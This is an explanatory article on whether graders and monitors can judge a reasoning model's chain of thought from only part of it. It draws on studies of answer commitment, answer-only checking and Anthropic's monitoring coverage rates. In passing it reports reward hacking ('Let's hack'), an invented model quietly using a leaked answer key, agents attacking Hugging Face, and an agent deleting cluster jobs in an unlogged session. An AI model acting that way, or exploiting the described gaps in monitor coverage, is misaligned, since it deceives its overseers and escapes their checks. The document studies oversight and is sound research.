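# Can graders read only part of a long chain of thought?

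## What does it mean for a grader to read only part of a chain of thought?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often at length, before it gives a final answer. This working is called its chain of thought, or trace for short. Older chat models could also reason in writing when asked, but reasoning models are trained to do it by default. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes the usual training method. The model attempts a problem, the reward depends on the final answer, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever reasoning tended to lead to a high reward. The trace also serves as working memory. Nearly all current language models use a network design called the transformer, which can carry out a sufficiently long series of dependent steps only by writing down intermediate results and reading them back.

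People other than a model's developers can learn something from its chain of thought. Models that exploit a flaw in their reward often write out the plan explicitly (Korbak and colleagues give the example "Let's hack"). But the chain of thought can leave out some reasoning, which stays in the network's internal activations.

A grader is any human or model that reads all or part of a trace and returns a judgement on it. Some graders, such as the process reward models that developers train to score individual reasoning steps, judge quality. Others, called monitors, look only for a particular behaviour, such as cheating on a test. Researchers who review transcripts by hand are also graders, as are users who look through a trace to decide whether to trust the answer.

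Developers use grades mainly in training and in audits. In training, the grade becomes a reward that changes the model. In an audit, people use the grade to decide whether to block an action, open an investigation or release a system, and the model stays the same. Partial reading, which means grading from less than the whole trace, is already normal in training, since a reward that depends only on the final answer ignores everything before it. Cost is one reason to leave out the trace, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives another in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company tries to keep the trace out of the reward for fear of teaching a model to hide its reasoning.

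### What it costs to read everything

Even a single trace can be hard to read. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) built a tool for inspecting traces of dozens to over a hundred steps, counting each sentence as one step. They first surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models online, giving them a trace with errors in it and asking them to understand it, find the faulty steps and work out the causes. Many found traces too long, repetitive and badly organised. Several could not connect premises to conclusions once the model had started to correct itself or branch off. These complaints give a fair idea of how much work it takes to read a trace, but a survey of nine people cannot establish how accurately humans do it.

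Agents, models that act through tools over many turns, produce far more text. In its April 2026 risk update on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported testing a monitor on transcripts with 200,000 or 400,000 tokens of harmless text added at the start. A token is a word or a fragment of one. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about ten hours to read 200,000 tokens, at roughly three quarters of a word per token.

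Models read faster than people, but running them costs money. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that it used roughly $400,000 in API credits while investigating how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. That sum covers experiments as well as reading. In response to the incident, OpenAI promised significantly more computing power for monitoring chains of thought.

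In the same update, Anthropic describes with unusual precision how much it reads. Two kinds of automated monitor review the traffic of most internal users after the fact. One receives only what the model wrote, while the other also receives the prompt. In the table below, a scaffold is the software that connects a model to its tools, and "extended thinking" is Anthropic's term for the trace.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share covered |
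|---|---|---|
| Extended thinking from the commonest agent scaffolds | Model's output only | All |
| Extended thinking with signs of tool use | Model's output only | 5% |
| Exchanges with action tool calls, commonest agent scaffolds | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| All traffic | Prompt and output | A further 0.02% |

The second monitor also reads whatever the first one flags. The 25% figure understates how much it sees, because a long agent transcript consists of many exchanges and the prompt of a late exchange usually includes much of the earlier history. If a transcript has ten such exchanges and each is drawn independently, the monitor has about a 94% chance of reading at least one. At a rate of 0.2%, by contrast, a single bad exchange has a 1 in 500 chance of being read.

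Humans review much less. The monitor that reads prompts flags about 1% of the internal traffic it sees, and a second stage discards 95% of those flags, leaving about five in every 10,000 exchanges. A tool summarises what remains, and researchers read on the order of 50 trajectories (records of an agent's run) a week across the whole pipeline. The system doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which has its own monitors, or most evaluations.

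The same percentages appear in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an account of the company's next risk report on the security blog ai.rud.is, so these rates apparently still held in August. On 31 August Anthropic announced that it had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents. It also conceded that for evaluations it had generally run automated reviews after the fact, on only a sample of transcripts.

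A developer can read an unread trace later if someone stored it. Anthropic logs all trajectories from reinforcement learning and most from evaluations for this purpose. As ai.rud.is recounts it, the August report describes an agent that deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster in a session that nobody had logged. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to check this against.

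### Four ways to read less

A grader can save effort by opening only some traces or by reading only part of each one, and these two methods miss faults in different patterns. Anthropic compares its gaps in coverage to a fixed reduction in recall, the share of traces with a fault that the grader flags. The comparison is reasonable as long as the choice of what to read is unrelated to where the faults are. This condition often fails when a grader reads only part of a trace. A grader who always stops at the same point will miss every fault beyond it, however many traces they open.

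Reading only the final answer takes the least compute. The grader compares the answer with a reference solution or, if it is a program, runs tests on it.

Truncation keeps a continuous stretch of the trace, normally the beginning. The cut may come after a set number of tokens or at the first candidate answer, meaning an answer the model states in its trace before giving the final one. Models often keep reasoning after that. A further stretch of reasoning is called a confirmatory round if it ends with the same answer, and a corrective round if it replaces a wrong candidate with a right one. The commitment point is the step after which the answer no longer changes. Researchers have to approximate this point, and they do so in different ways.

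With a summary, the grader reads a shorter text that another model, or the same one, has written about the trace. The summarising model still has to process the full trace, so a summary saves the grader time but doesn't reduce the total amount of reading. Many people read this way without choosing to, because products such as ChatGPT often summarise the reasoning or hide parts of it, as Chen and colleagues point out.

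Finally, a grader can read scattered passages, chosen at random or with a keyword search, a classifier or the scores of a process reward model. People also choose passages themselves. Chen and colleagues surveyed nine users who had the same trace. Some went to the initial plan, others went to the key assumptions, and one looked for errors in the repetitive parts, so they would have missed different things.

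Laboratories combine these methods. Anthropic samples exchanges, summarises the flagged ones and has people read a few in detail. Its researchers also spent tens of hours reading transcripts by hand to check the models that score behaviour in training and in its automated audits. They chose a substantial minority of these transcripts at random, by text search or by other means independent of any model's score. A review of only the transcripts with suspicious scores would very likely have missed those that the scorer had wrongly passed.

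### Redundant for which question?

Whether a grader can leave out a passage depends on what the grader wants to know. Let Q be the question, K the text that the grader keeps and S the passage that the grader skips. S is redundant for Q, given K, when

P(Q | K, S) = P(Q | K)

If a reader already has K, also reading S doesn't change the probability they assign to any possible answer to Q.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) uses a similar idea. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict "properties of interest" about an agent's behaviour, and its tests cover different properties. In some, the monitor has to detect that a planted hint changed the model's behaviour. In others, it has to identify which of several possible solution routes the model took, or predict whether the model gamed its reward. The part of a chain of thought that is enough for one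 of these tasks may be useless for the others.

An invented example shows how much the questions can differ. A model works through a math problem in a trace of 200 steps. At step 40 it states a false lemma (an intermediate result) and builds on it. At step 100 it gives its first candidate answer. It then rechecks that answer in five rounds of 20 steps each, and every round ends with the same answer. At step 170, in the fourth round, the model remarks that its result agrees with the answer key, which it had found among the task's files. It never mentions the key again. The final answer is correct.

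Suppose a grader has read the first 100 steps of a 200-step chain of thought. How much the rest matters depends on where the decisive step is, meaning the passage that settles the grader's question. If the grader wants to predict the model's answer, the last 100 steps add little, provided that models of this kind rarely change their answers so late. If the grader wants to know whether the argument is sound, the decisive step is 40, and the later steps matter only if one of them reopens the lemma. If the grader wants to know whether the model used a leaked key, the decisive step is 170, in the half that added little to predicting the answer.

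People confuse a causal version of the first question with the third. A researcher could delete step 170, let the model continue from there and find that it gives the same answer. This would show that the remark did not affect the model's answer, but not that a grader can do without it, because a grader looking for a leak would reach a different verdict after reading the remark.

Averages hide this kind of loss. Suppose, again for illustration, that one trace in 1,000 contains such a remark and that the first hundred steps never give any sign of it. After those steps, a careful reader puts the probability of a visible leak at 0.1%. The second half lowers that probability to zero in 999 traces and raises it to nearly 100% in the other one. The average shift is tiny, so someone who measured it might well conclude that the second half was dispensable. An auditor who therefore skipped the second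 half would miss every leak the audit was meant to find.

Whether a passage is redundant also depends on what else the grader keeps. If the model had mentioned the key at step 170 and again at step 190, the grader could safely drop either mention, but not both. Testing each passage separately and then discarding all the redundant ones could therefore lose information.

The equation describes an ideal reader, and real graders do worse even when they read the whole text. Anthropic's output-only monitor flagged 72% of synthetic traces in which a model played a misaligned character. In some of the traces it missed, the model considered a harmful action and then rejected it. Extra text can also mislead a grader, since five rounds of agreement could make a tired human more confident in an argument even though they add no evidence. A real grader also has a false-alarm rate, the share of faultless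 traces it flags, and more text gives it more chances to raise a false alarm.

### Which fault each reader could see

The four methods differ in whether they show the grader the text relevant to each of the two faults in the invented trace. The table shows only whether the grader gets that text, and a grader may read a passage and still miss what is wrong with it.

| What the grader reads | False lemma, step 40 | Remark about the key, step 170 |
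|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | No | No |
| Steps 1 to 100 | Yes | No |
| A summary of the trace | If the summary keeps the lemma in checkable form | If the summary keeps the remark |
| 20 steps chosen at random | One chance in ten | One chance in ten |
| Passages that state mathematical claims | Yes | Probably not |
| Passages that mention a key | No | Yes, if the search matches the wording |

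If the final answer had been wrong, a grader who saw only that answer would have known that something had failed, but not that the fault was at step 40. Naming the step where a fault occurs is a further task, called localisation. Truncation could also remove the start of the chain instead of the end. A grader who read only the last 50 steps would find the remark and miss the lemma.

The random sample is slightly less even-handed in practice than it looks in the table. The remark at step 170 makes sense by itself, so a grader who draws it needs little else. But a false lemma can look plausible without the definitions and assumptions that come before it, and a random sample of 20 steps will probably leave out most of those. The chance of drawing both steps is slightly under one in a hundred.

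How well a selection works depends on how well its designer anticipated the grader's question. Chen and colleagues' tool sets aside sentences with no checkable claim, such as "This seems reasonable", before it tests the logic. That is sensible for finding errors in an argument, but a similar filter could easily discard a passing comment about an answer key, since the proof does not depend on it.

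The summary row is the hardest to fill in because the result depends on both the summariser and the grader. The summariser has to notice the fault or reproduce the passage closely enough to preserve it, and the grader then has to recognise it in the shorter version. If the proof is flawed, a summary such as "the model proves a lemma and derives the answer" repeats the model's mistake as fact.

Reading all 200 steps would show the grader both faults, but only because the model happened to write the remark down. If it had used the key without mentioning it, the full trace would not have shown the leak either. Korbak and colleagues warn that when a task does not require the model to reason in writing, a harmless-looking trace is not strong evidence that the model behaved well.

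## How much of a long trace comes after the model has settled on its answer?

Estimates of how much of a trace reasoning models write after reaching an answer range from about 15% to about half, and up to 80% for questions that mainly test recall. Researchers usually measure this text because they want to cut it and save computing power. Much of the variation comes from how they decide that a model has settled. Some look for answers in the written text, some interrupt the model and ask for its answer, and some read the network's activations, the internal numbers it computes for every token.

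### Answers in the written text

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, searched for written answers in the traces of eight open-weight reasoning models, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, working on problems from five mathematics benchmarks. Each model made 32 attempts at each of the 60 problems in the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school competition, and four at each of 83 problems from AMC, an easier one. It made one attempt at each of the 675 problems in OlympiadBench and the 500 in MATH-500, for a total of 3,427 traces per model. AIME problems account for 56% of the traces, so they weigh heavily in any figure pooled across all traces.

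To find the candidate answers, the researchers gave another language model the problem and the trace with its lines numbered. This model listed every line that stated an answer or left only a trivial step, such as reducing a fraction. They told it not to solve the problem or judge whether an answer was right. A rule-based program then compared each candidate with the correct answer.

Four people checked 426 candidates from 100 randomly chosen traces. They judged that the extractor had picked a suitable line in 94.1% of cases and put the answer in the right form in 94.0%. They saw only the lines it had picked, so the check doesn't measure how often it missed an answer. The researchers also tried a second extractor model and a second prompt, and the first candidate appeared at similar positions each time.

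A round runs from one candidate answer to the next, and Kang and colleagues sorted the rounds into five types.

| Answer before the round | Answer after the round | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | Right | Corrective |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | Neither |
| Right | Wrong | Neither |

Over 90% of rounds were confirmatory, and for most models fewer than 2% were corrective. These percentages count each round equally, regardless of length. The extractor also recorded every restatement of an answer, so a model that writes "so the answer is 38" and repeats it on the next line has completed a confirmatory round without checking anything. The average trace had about three rounds, so if 2% of rounds were corrective, up to 6% of traces could contain a correction.

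Token counts give a better idea of how much reading is involved. The article's main text reports that 16.8% to 47.8% of tokens come after the first candidate answer, depending on the model. The counts in its appendix work out to somewhat lower shares, about 15% to 41% when averaged over the five benchmarks. Between the first candidate and the final answer, the models' accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

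The next table breaks the appendix figures down by benchmark, as plain averages over the eight models.

| Benchmark | Tokens before first candidate | Tokens after it | Share after it | Candidates per trace | Accuracy gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 11,061 | 2,703 | 20% | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 9,701 | 2,782 | 22% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 6,348 | 2,883 | 31% | 4.8 | 6.0 |
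| AMC | 5,687 | 2,649 | 32% | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| MATH-500 | 2,289 | 2,063 | 47% | 5.6 | 3.8 |

The first answer comes later on harder problems. Kang and colleagues conclude that models reflect more on easy problems than on hard ones. Models do go through more rounds of reflection on easy problems, but the number of tokens after the first answer hardly varies, from about 2,100 to 2,900. These tokens make up a high share of the trace on MATH-500 mainly because the work before the first answer is short. A grader who stops at the first answer therefore skips the smallest share of the trace on the hardest problems, which also have the longest traces.

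The change in accuracy after the first answer also varies a good deal around the averages. One of the smaller DeepSeek models lost 2.1 points on AMC, while Magistral Small gained 8.6 points on OlympiadBench. Even a modest gain can remove many of the errors. Qwen3-8B went from 92.2% to 97.4% on MATH-500, which cut its error rate by two thirds. Some of these gains may come from the extractor, since a first answer it misread would usually be counted as wrong.

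### Asking the model before it has finished

A model may be able to give its answer before the answer appears in its trace. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, tested this on complete traces from five open-weight models. They divided each trace into steps of one or more paragraphs. After each step, they added a line prompting the model for a final answer and recorded its response as a trial answer. They define the golden step as the earliest step at which the trial answer matches the model's eventual answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

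Across the five models, 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens came after the golden step. The problems came from MATH-500, AIME, OlympiadBench and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, appears in both studies. Kang and colleagues found that at most 25% of its tokens follow the first written candidate answer on any benchmark, while Min and colleagues found that at least 41% follow the golden step. The two sets of problems overlap but aren't identical, which could explain part of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from stretches in which the model would already give its eventual answer if asked but has not yet written it. A grader can't tell from the text alone where such a stretch begins. Finding out requires access to the model and one extra run per step.

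The golden step also comes before the commitment point in some traces, because it marks the first trial answer that matches the final one, not the last change of answer. For example, a trace might have seven equally long steps, with trial answers of 7, 7, 12, 15, 12, 12 and 12 after them and a final answer of 12. The golden step is the third, with 57% of the text after it, but the model then switches to 15 and returns to 12 only at the fifth step, with 29% of the text left. Early matches can also be luck, because a random guess among four options matches the final answer one time in four. For both reasons, 41% to 52% is best read as an upper estimate of how much text follows commitment on these problems.

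### Why early agreement is a poor sign of commitment

The same sequence shows how stopping a model in the middle of its reasoning can go wrong. A program that stops the model once two trial answers agree would end this trace at the second step, with 7 as the answer.

Min and colleagues tested Answer Convergence, a rule of this kind proposed by other researchers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, it cut token use by 91%, but average accuracy fell from 81.7% to 23.2%. Accuracy on both AIME sets fell from 83.3% to zero. The average output on AIME 2024 shrank from 16,354 tokens to 921, so the rule usually stopped the model very early in its reasoning.

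When a prompt demands an answer after a few paragraphs, the model can only guess. The next paragraph may set up an equation or try a special case without giving the model any reason to change its guess, so the second trial answer is the same as the first. This agreement shows that little happened between the two trials, but not that the model has finished.

To see how common this is, Min and colleagues applied a stricter rule, three identical trial answers in a row, to complete traces. When a trace first met this rule, the answer was wrong in 64% of cases on average, and in up to 83% on the AIME problems. In 55% of these failures, the model reached the correct answer later in the trace. Together, these averages suggest that about a third of such stops would have turned a correct result into a wrong one. Min and colleagues also tried requiring up to eight identical answers on two benchmarks,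 but found no setting that was both safe and efficient.

A confidence threshold did somewhat better. When the model first assigned a high probability to its trial answer, that answer was wrong in 44% of cases.

Answers that the model writes unprompted are much better evidence. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to monitor Qwen3-8B and stop it once it had written its first candidate answer. This saved 29.9% of the tokens, and accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 80.9%. They then added a second small model that predicted, from the problem alone, whether a correction was likely, and if so let the reasoning run to the third candidate. Using both models saved 24.5% of the tokens, with 81.8% accuracy. The two experiments used different models and partly different problems, but the gap between a 4-point loss and a 58-point loss is too large for those differences to explain. A model has usually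 done the reasoning behind a candidate answer by the time it writes that answer down.

Min and colleagues' method, PUMA, uses a small model to compare each step with the one before. PUMA prompts the reasoning model for a trial answer only when a step seems to add nothing new, and it normally stops the model if two trial answers match with high confidence. Across the five models, PUMA cut 26.2% of tokens, a little over half of those that came after the golden step, and kept average accuracy at about the level of the full traces.

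PUMA saved less outside mathematics when the problems were hard. It cut 4% to 18% of the tokens on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 16% to 39% on MATH-500. On LiveCodeBench, a set of 880 programming problems, it cut 18% to 19% and lost at most 1.5 points of accuracy. On questions about images, most of them mathematical, it cut between a quarter and a third. These figures depend on how cautious the method is, so they give only a rough idea of how much text follows the answer in each field.

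PUMA's cuts made little difference to accuracy but affected the traces' grades. Min and colleagues asked a GPT-5.4 model to score full and shortened traces on scales from 10 to 100.

| Criterion | Full trace | Shortened by PUMA |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 67.6 | 64.8 |
| Coherence | 41.5 | 57.5 |
| Conciseness | 15.7 | 40.2 |
| Justification | 51.8 | 54.8 |

A higher score for conciseness was to be expected, but coherence rose by 16 points as well.

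### Answers in the activations

Interrupting a model with a prompt that forces it to answer changes what it is doing. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier, that doesn't require an interruption. It predicts the model's final answer from the activations up to any given point in the trace. They compared the probe's accuracy with that of forced answers and of a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read only the text so far and could decline to answer if the text did not yet indicate a choice.

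The researchers applied all three methods to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and to GPT-OSS 120B. On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects that mostly requires recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate almost from the first step. The monitor reached similar accuracy much later. On GPQA-Diamond, which needs several steps of reasoning, all three started near chance and improved gradually.

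Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe and the monitor improve over the course of a trace. A difference near zero means that the text reveals the answer about as fast as the activations do. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the text lagged somewhat behind the activations even on the hard questions. Using the probe to stop the models early saved up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

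The share depends on the question and the model, so it is hard to quote one percentage for reasoning models in general. On MMLU-Redux, the probe could predict the final answer earlier in the trace for larger models. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. Both tests offer four fixed options, which suits a classifier. Open-ended answers would be harder to predict.

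Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost exclusively in traces where the probe showed large shifts in the model's leaning. The evidence was inconsistent on whether they happened at the same step as those shifts. A passage that begins "wait" therefore suggests that the model was undecided at some point in the trace, but does not reliably show when.

### Does the answer survive a cut?

If a model has committed to an answer, removing the later steps should not change it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested this on seven benchmarks with open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters. They estimated commitment with the logit lens, which converts a network's intermediate activations into probabilities for the next word. They counted a model as committed when the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, so their measure can't detect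 commitment to a wrong answer.

Their detectors looked for steps where this estimate did not match the written trace. The most common mismatch, at 58% of detections, was what they call a confabulated step, where the estimate has stopped changing but the model is still writing what looks like reasoning. In 314 traces with such steps, the committed answer never changed during a confabulated step.

The truncation test used 2,088 traces in which only this detector had fired. Each trace was cut at three places: the confabulated step where the correct answer was most probable, a step one or two away, and a random step. The model was asked for its answer after each cut. Because all three cuts came from the same trace, problem difficulty could not explain differences in accuracy. Accuracy was 2.8 points higher at the confabulated step than at the nearby step, and 7.8 points higher than at the random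 one.

Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the model no longer needed the text after the cut. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because they chose the step at which the model gave the correct answer its highest probability, so good accuracy there is partly a result of the selection. Both comparisons are also with other cuts, so neither shows how much accuracy the model lost relative to the full trace, which a grader would need to know before discarding the rest.

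The average also combines quite different results. The advantage over the neighbouring cut was 8.0 points on a logical deduction task, 7.7 on a task that involves tracking shuffled objects and 4.5 on MMLU-Pro, a harder test related to MMLU-Redux. There was no effect on MATH-500 or GPQA-Diamond. On PrOntoQA, a test of symbolic logic, the difference was −4.5 points, though that could be chance. Li and colleagues suggest that on the harder tasks the model was still computing its answer at the step they had marked as confabulated. The effect was clear in models with 12 to 14 billion parameters but not statistically significant in smaller or larger ones.

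In 410 traces, cutting at a sudden jump in the probability of the answer gave accuracy 4.6 points higher than the neighbouring cut. This result also went against the researchers' prediction that such a jump would mark hidden computation and that cutting there would hurt accuracy. They now think the jump marks the moment when the model finishes committing to its answer. A follow-up on 73 traces fits this explanation. Cutting after the jump gave a 13.7-point advantage over the neighbouring cut, while cutting before it gave no significant difference. However, the follow-up sample is small, and the researchers arrived at the explanation after seeing the first result.

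In a separate experiment that avoids the problem of cutting, Li and colleagues kept the trace at full length but replaced the text of a confabulated step with a passage of the same length from another problem's trace. Accuracy changed by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, but fell by about 2 points when they replaced other steps. PrOntoQA was again an exception, with a loss of 8.8 points. On most tasks, then, the model didn't need the content of the confabulated steps.

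### What hindsight adds, and how much it can save

A program that stops a model has to predict whether the answer will change later, but a grader with the finished trace can check. The grader lists all the candidate answers in order and works backwards from the final one until the answer differs. The commitment point is the first candidate after that different answer. In the sequence 7, 7, 12, 15, 12, 12, 12, it is the fifth candidate, and the early agreement on 7 causes no difficulty because the grader can see the later answers. The high failure rates that Min and colleagues found for stopping rules therefore don't carry over to grading.

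Hindsight still has limits. It applies to the answers that the model wrote, and the model may have committed earlier or had doubts that it never put into words. It also doesn't rule out that the later text contains something else the grader is looking for. And someone or something has to go through the whole trace to list the candidates. A cheap model can do this, and the detector that Kang and colleagues trained has only 1.7 billion parameters, but the cost comes off the saving:

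net saving = s − c

Here s is the fraction of the trace after the commitment point, and c is the effort needed to find that point, as a fraction of the effort needed to grade the full trace.

Even if finding the point takes no work, the saving can't exceed s. With Min and colleagues' 41% to 52%, the grader still has to read 48% to 59% of the text, which reduces the work by a factor of 1.7 to 2.1. With the 15% to 41% from Kang and colleagues' token counts, the factor is only 1.2 to 1.7. Recall questions allow a larger saving, and 80% would let a grader read five traces in the time it takes to read one in full, but their traces are seldom the ones that take longest to read.

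At the upper estimate, a person who needs ten hours to read a 200,000-token transcript would need between five and six. This assumes that an agent's transcript has the same proportions as a trace from a mathematics or science problem, which none of these four studies tested. A monitoring budget that covers 0.2% of exchanges, the lowest rate in Anthropic's account of its API traffic, could cover about 0.4% instead.

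## Can a grader skip the reasoning and check only the final answer?

Checking only the final answer removes almost all of a grader's reading, because a trace of ten thousand tokens may end in a single number. Skipping everything after the commitment point cuts the reading roughly in half at best. Most widely used benchmarks already check only the answer. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that these checks are appealing because they are simple, objective and easy to compare across models. But a model can also reach a right answer from memory, or by making two mistakes that cancel out, and an answer check can't distinguish these cases from sound reasoning. How much a grader loses depends on how often a right answer has a fault behind it, and on whether the grader needs to know about the fault.

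### Right answers with errors behind them

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every question once. To make lucky guesses less likely, the researchers kept only questions that need several steps and have an exact answer, not multiple-choice options. They asked the models to write their solutions in numbered steps. The faulty solutions typically had 10 to 13 steps, far fewer than in the traces that reasoning models write for themselves.

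The researchers recorded whether each final answer was right and which step, if any, first contained a false statement. Physicists annotated 174 of the solutions, and two language models debated the labels for all 237. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label.

| Final answer | Reasoning | Solutions | Answer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | No error | 130 | Passes |
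| Right | Contains an error | 24 | Passes |
| Wrong | Contains an error | 83 | Flags |

Consider a rule that flags a solution exactly when its final answer differs from the reference answer. It catches 83 of the 107 faulty solutions, a recall of 77.6%, and raises no false alarms. Yeadon and colleagues score graders by balanced accuracy, on which guessing gives 0.5:

balanced accuracy = (recall + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2 = (0.776 + 1 − 0) / 2 = 0.888

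Eight language models read the full solutions without a reference answer and averaged 0.637. The best of them, Anthropic's Fable 5, reached 0.844. The rule scored higher than all eight, but it missed all 24 solutions that reached a right answer despite an error, and it can never identify a faulty step.

The rule scored high partly because most of the 107 faulty solutions ended in a wrong answer. If half of them had ended in a right answer, its recall would have been 50% and its balanced accuracy 0.75.

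### How a reference answer changes the reading

A grader could also read the reasoning alongside the reference answer, which should combine the strengths of both methods. Yeadon and colleagues tested this with the same eight graders and solutions. Average balanced accuracy rose from 0.637 with no reference answer to 0.712 when the prompt included the answer but labeled it unverified, and to 0.796 when the prompt labeled it correct.

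The improvement came mainly from solutions with wrong answers, where certification raised recall by 29.9 percentage points. On the 24 solutions with a right answer and a hidden error, recall changed by −8.3 points (95% confidence interval −19.6 to +3.0), which isn't evidence of a gain or firm evidence of a loss. The prompt had told the graders that a correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

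Comparing a solution's final answer with a reference answer takes little skill. Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model, scored 0.528 without the reference answer, barely above chance. With it, Qwen caught 96.2% of the solutions with wrong answers, almost as many as Fable 5, which caught 98.8%. Even with the reference answer, the graders named the first false step in only 37.9% of faulty solutions, compared with 26.1% without it.

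Solutions with right and wrong answers may differ in other ways, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which they changed only the certified answer. They took 82 solutions with wrong answers and told seven of the graders that each solution's answer was correct. The graders flagged 65.9 percentage points fewer solutions than when they had the true reference answer, and 38.9 points fewer than when they had no reference answer.

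The false certificate also made graders pass solutions whose errors they had found without it. In 177 cases, a grader with no reference answer had identified the exact step containing the error. Given the false certificate, it passed the same solution in 98 of those cases, compared with 2 when given the true answer. Stronger graders were no less susceptible. Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of the solutions without a reference answer and 19.2% with the false certificate.

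The researchers then did the reverse with 50 sound solutions, presenting as correct a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The flagging rate rose by 58.0 points. In 82.9% of the newly flagged cases, the grader blamed a specific step in the reasoning rather than the conclusion, although the annotators had found no error there.

A grader can reasonably trust a certified answer, because matching a reliable key is evidence that the solution is sound. But the grade then largely repeats the result of an answer check, so anyone who requested a full reading learns less about the argument than they would expect from the score.

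Software that detects hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported output, shows the same dependence. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, tested such detectors on responses with the reasoning left intact. They either replaced the final answer with the correct one or deleted the lines that announced it. They then measured how often a detector rated a faulty response as more suspect than a sound one, where 50% is chance. RACE, a detector designed to assess reasoning as well as answers, scored 59% on one model's science responses with the answers deleted, but only 24% with correct answers pasted in. Some of the other detectors fell to exactly 50% with pasted-in answers, which is less surprising because they compare answers across several responses, and the change had made all the answers the same.

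Examples in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) show that a model can read a whole solution without grading its reasoning. One grader solved the problem itself, confirmed the final answer and missed that the steps were scrambled. Another noticed that the order was reversed, but made up a justification and gave full marks.

### How much do the hidden errors matter?

Most of the 24 hidden errors in the physics solutions did little harm. Eight occurred in a line of thought that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips too small to affect the answer. Only two undermined the argument for the answer. In one of these, the question asked whether a resonance frequency goes up or down when a violinist fits a mute. The model answered "down" because a different quantity, an amplitude, goes down. The answer was correct, but the frequency goes down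 because the mute adds mass.

Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (16%) contained a false statement, but only two (1.3%) lacked a valid argument for the answer. How often the answer check failed therefore depends on which of these flaws the grader wants to catch. Both percentages are imprecise because there were so few cases. The lead author had to decide the label for 16 of the 24. The people and models who set the labels could also see the reference answers, which may have led them to overlook subtle errors in solutions that ended correctly.

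Reading the solutions would not have caught all of these errors either. Without a reference answer, the eight graders on average flagged about half of the 24, but they also flagged about a third of the sound solutions. Graders who skip the reasoning miss only the errors they would have caught by reading it, and some of the eight were weak graders.

In some other tasks, a larger share of faulty reasoning still reaches the right answer. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark, tests whether each step of a model's reasoning is faithful to a given text. Of the traces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer, compared with 22% of the faulty physics solutions. In some cases the model relied on remembered facts that happened to agree with the text, and in others it later corrected its mistake.

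### Harder problems and invalid traces

Physics solutions are hard enough to judge that experts disagree, so *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used problems that a program can check. The problems come from iGSM, a synthetic set of school-style word problems in which each quantity depends on others. A problem might state how many manatees live in each salt marsh and how many organs of each kind a manatee has, then ask for the number of organs per marsh. The program has the correct inputs for each step, and it accepts a trace only if every step uses them, gets the arithmetic right and refers only to quantities already defined. The trace must also end with the requested quantity.

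The researchers trained a small, 124-million-parameter model only on valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations. They tested it on 4,096 problems at each of several difficulty levels, including levels harder than any it had seen in training. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from their counts.

| Operations | Right answers | Right answers with an invalid trace | All invalid traces | Invalid traces with a right answer |
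|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 (0.5%) | 49 | 41% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 (7.5%) | 810 | 32% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 (31.6%) | 2,361 | 32% |

On problems at the limit of what the model had trained on, correct answers almost always came with valid reasoning traces, but on the hardest problems, nearly a third of correct answers came with invalid traces.

As problems get harder, invalid traces grow from about 1% of the total to 58%, so many more of them reach right answers and pass an answer check. The check doesn't get worse at catching them. It misses roughly a third at both 20 and 23 operations, and 41% at 15 operations, though that last figure comes from only 49 traces. A grader who has confirmed on familiar problems that right answers come with valid reasoning can't assume the same for harder ones.

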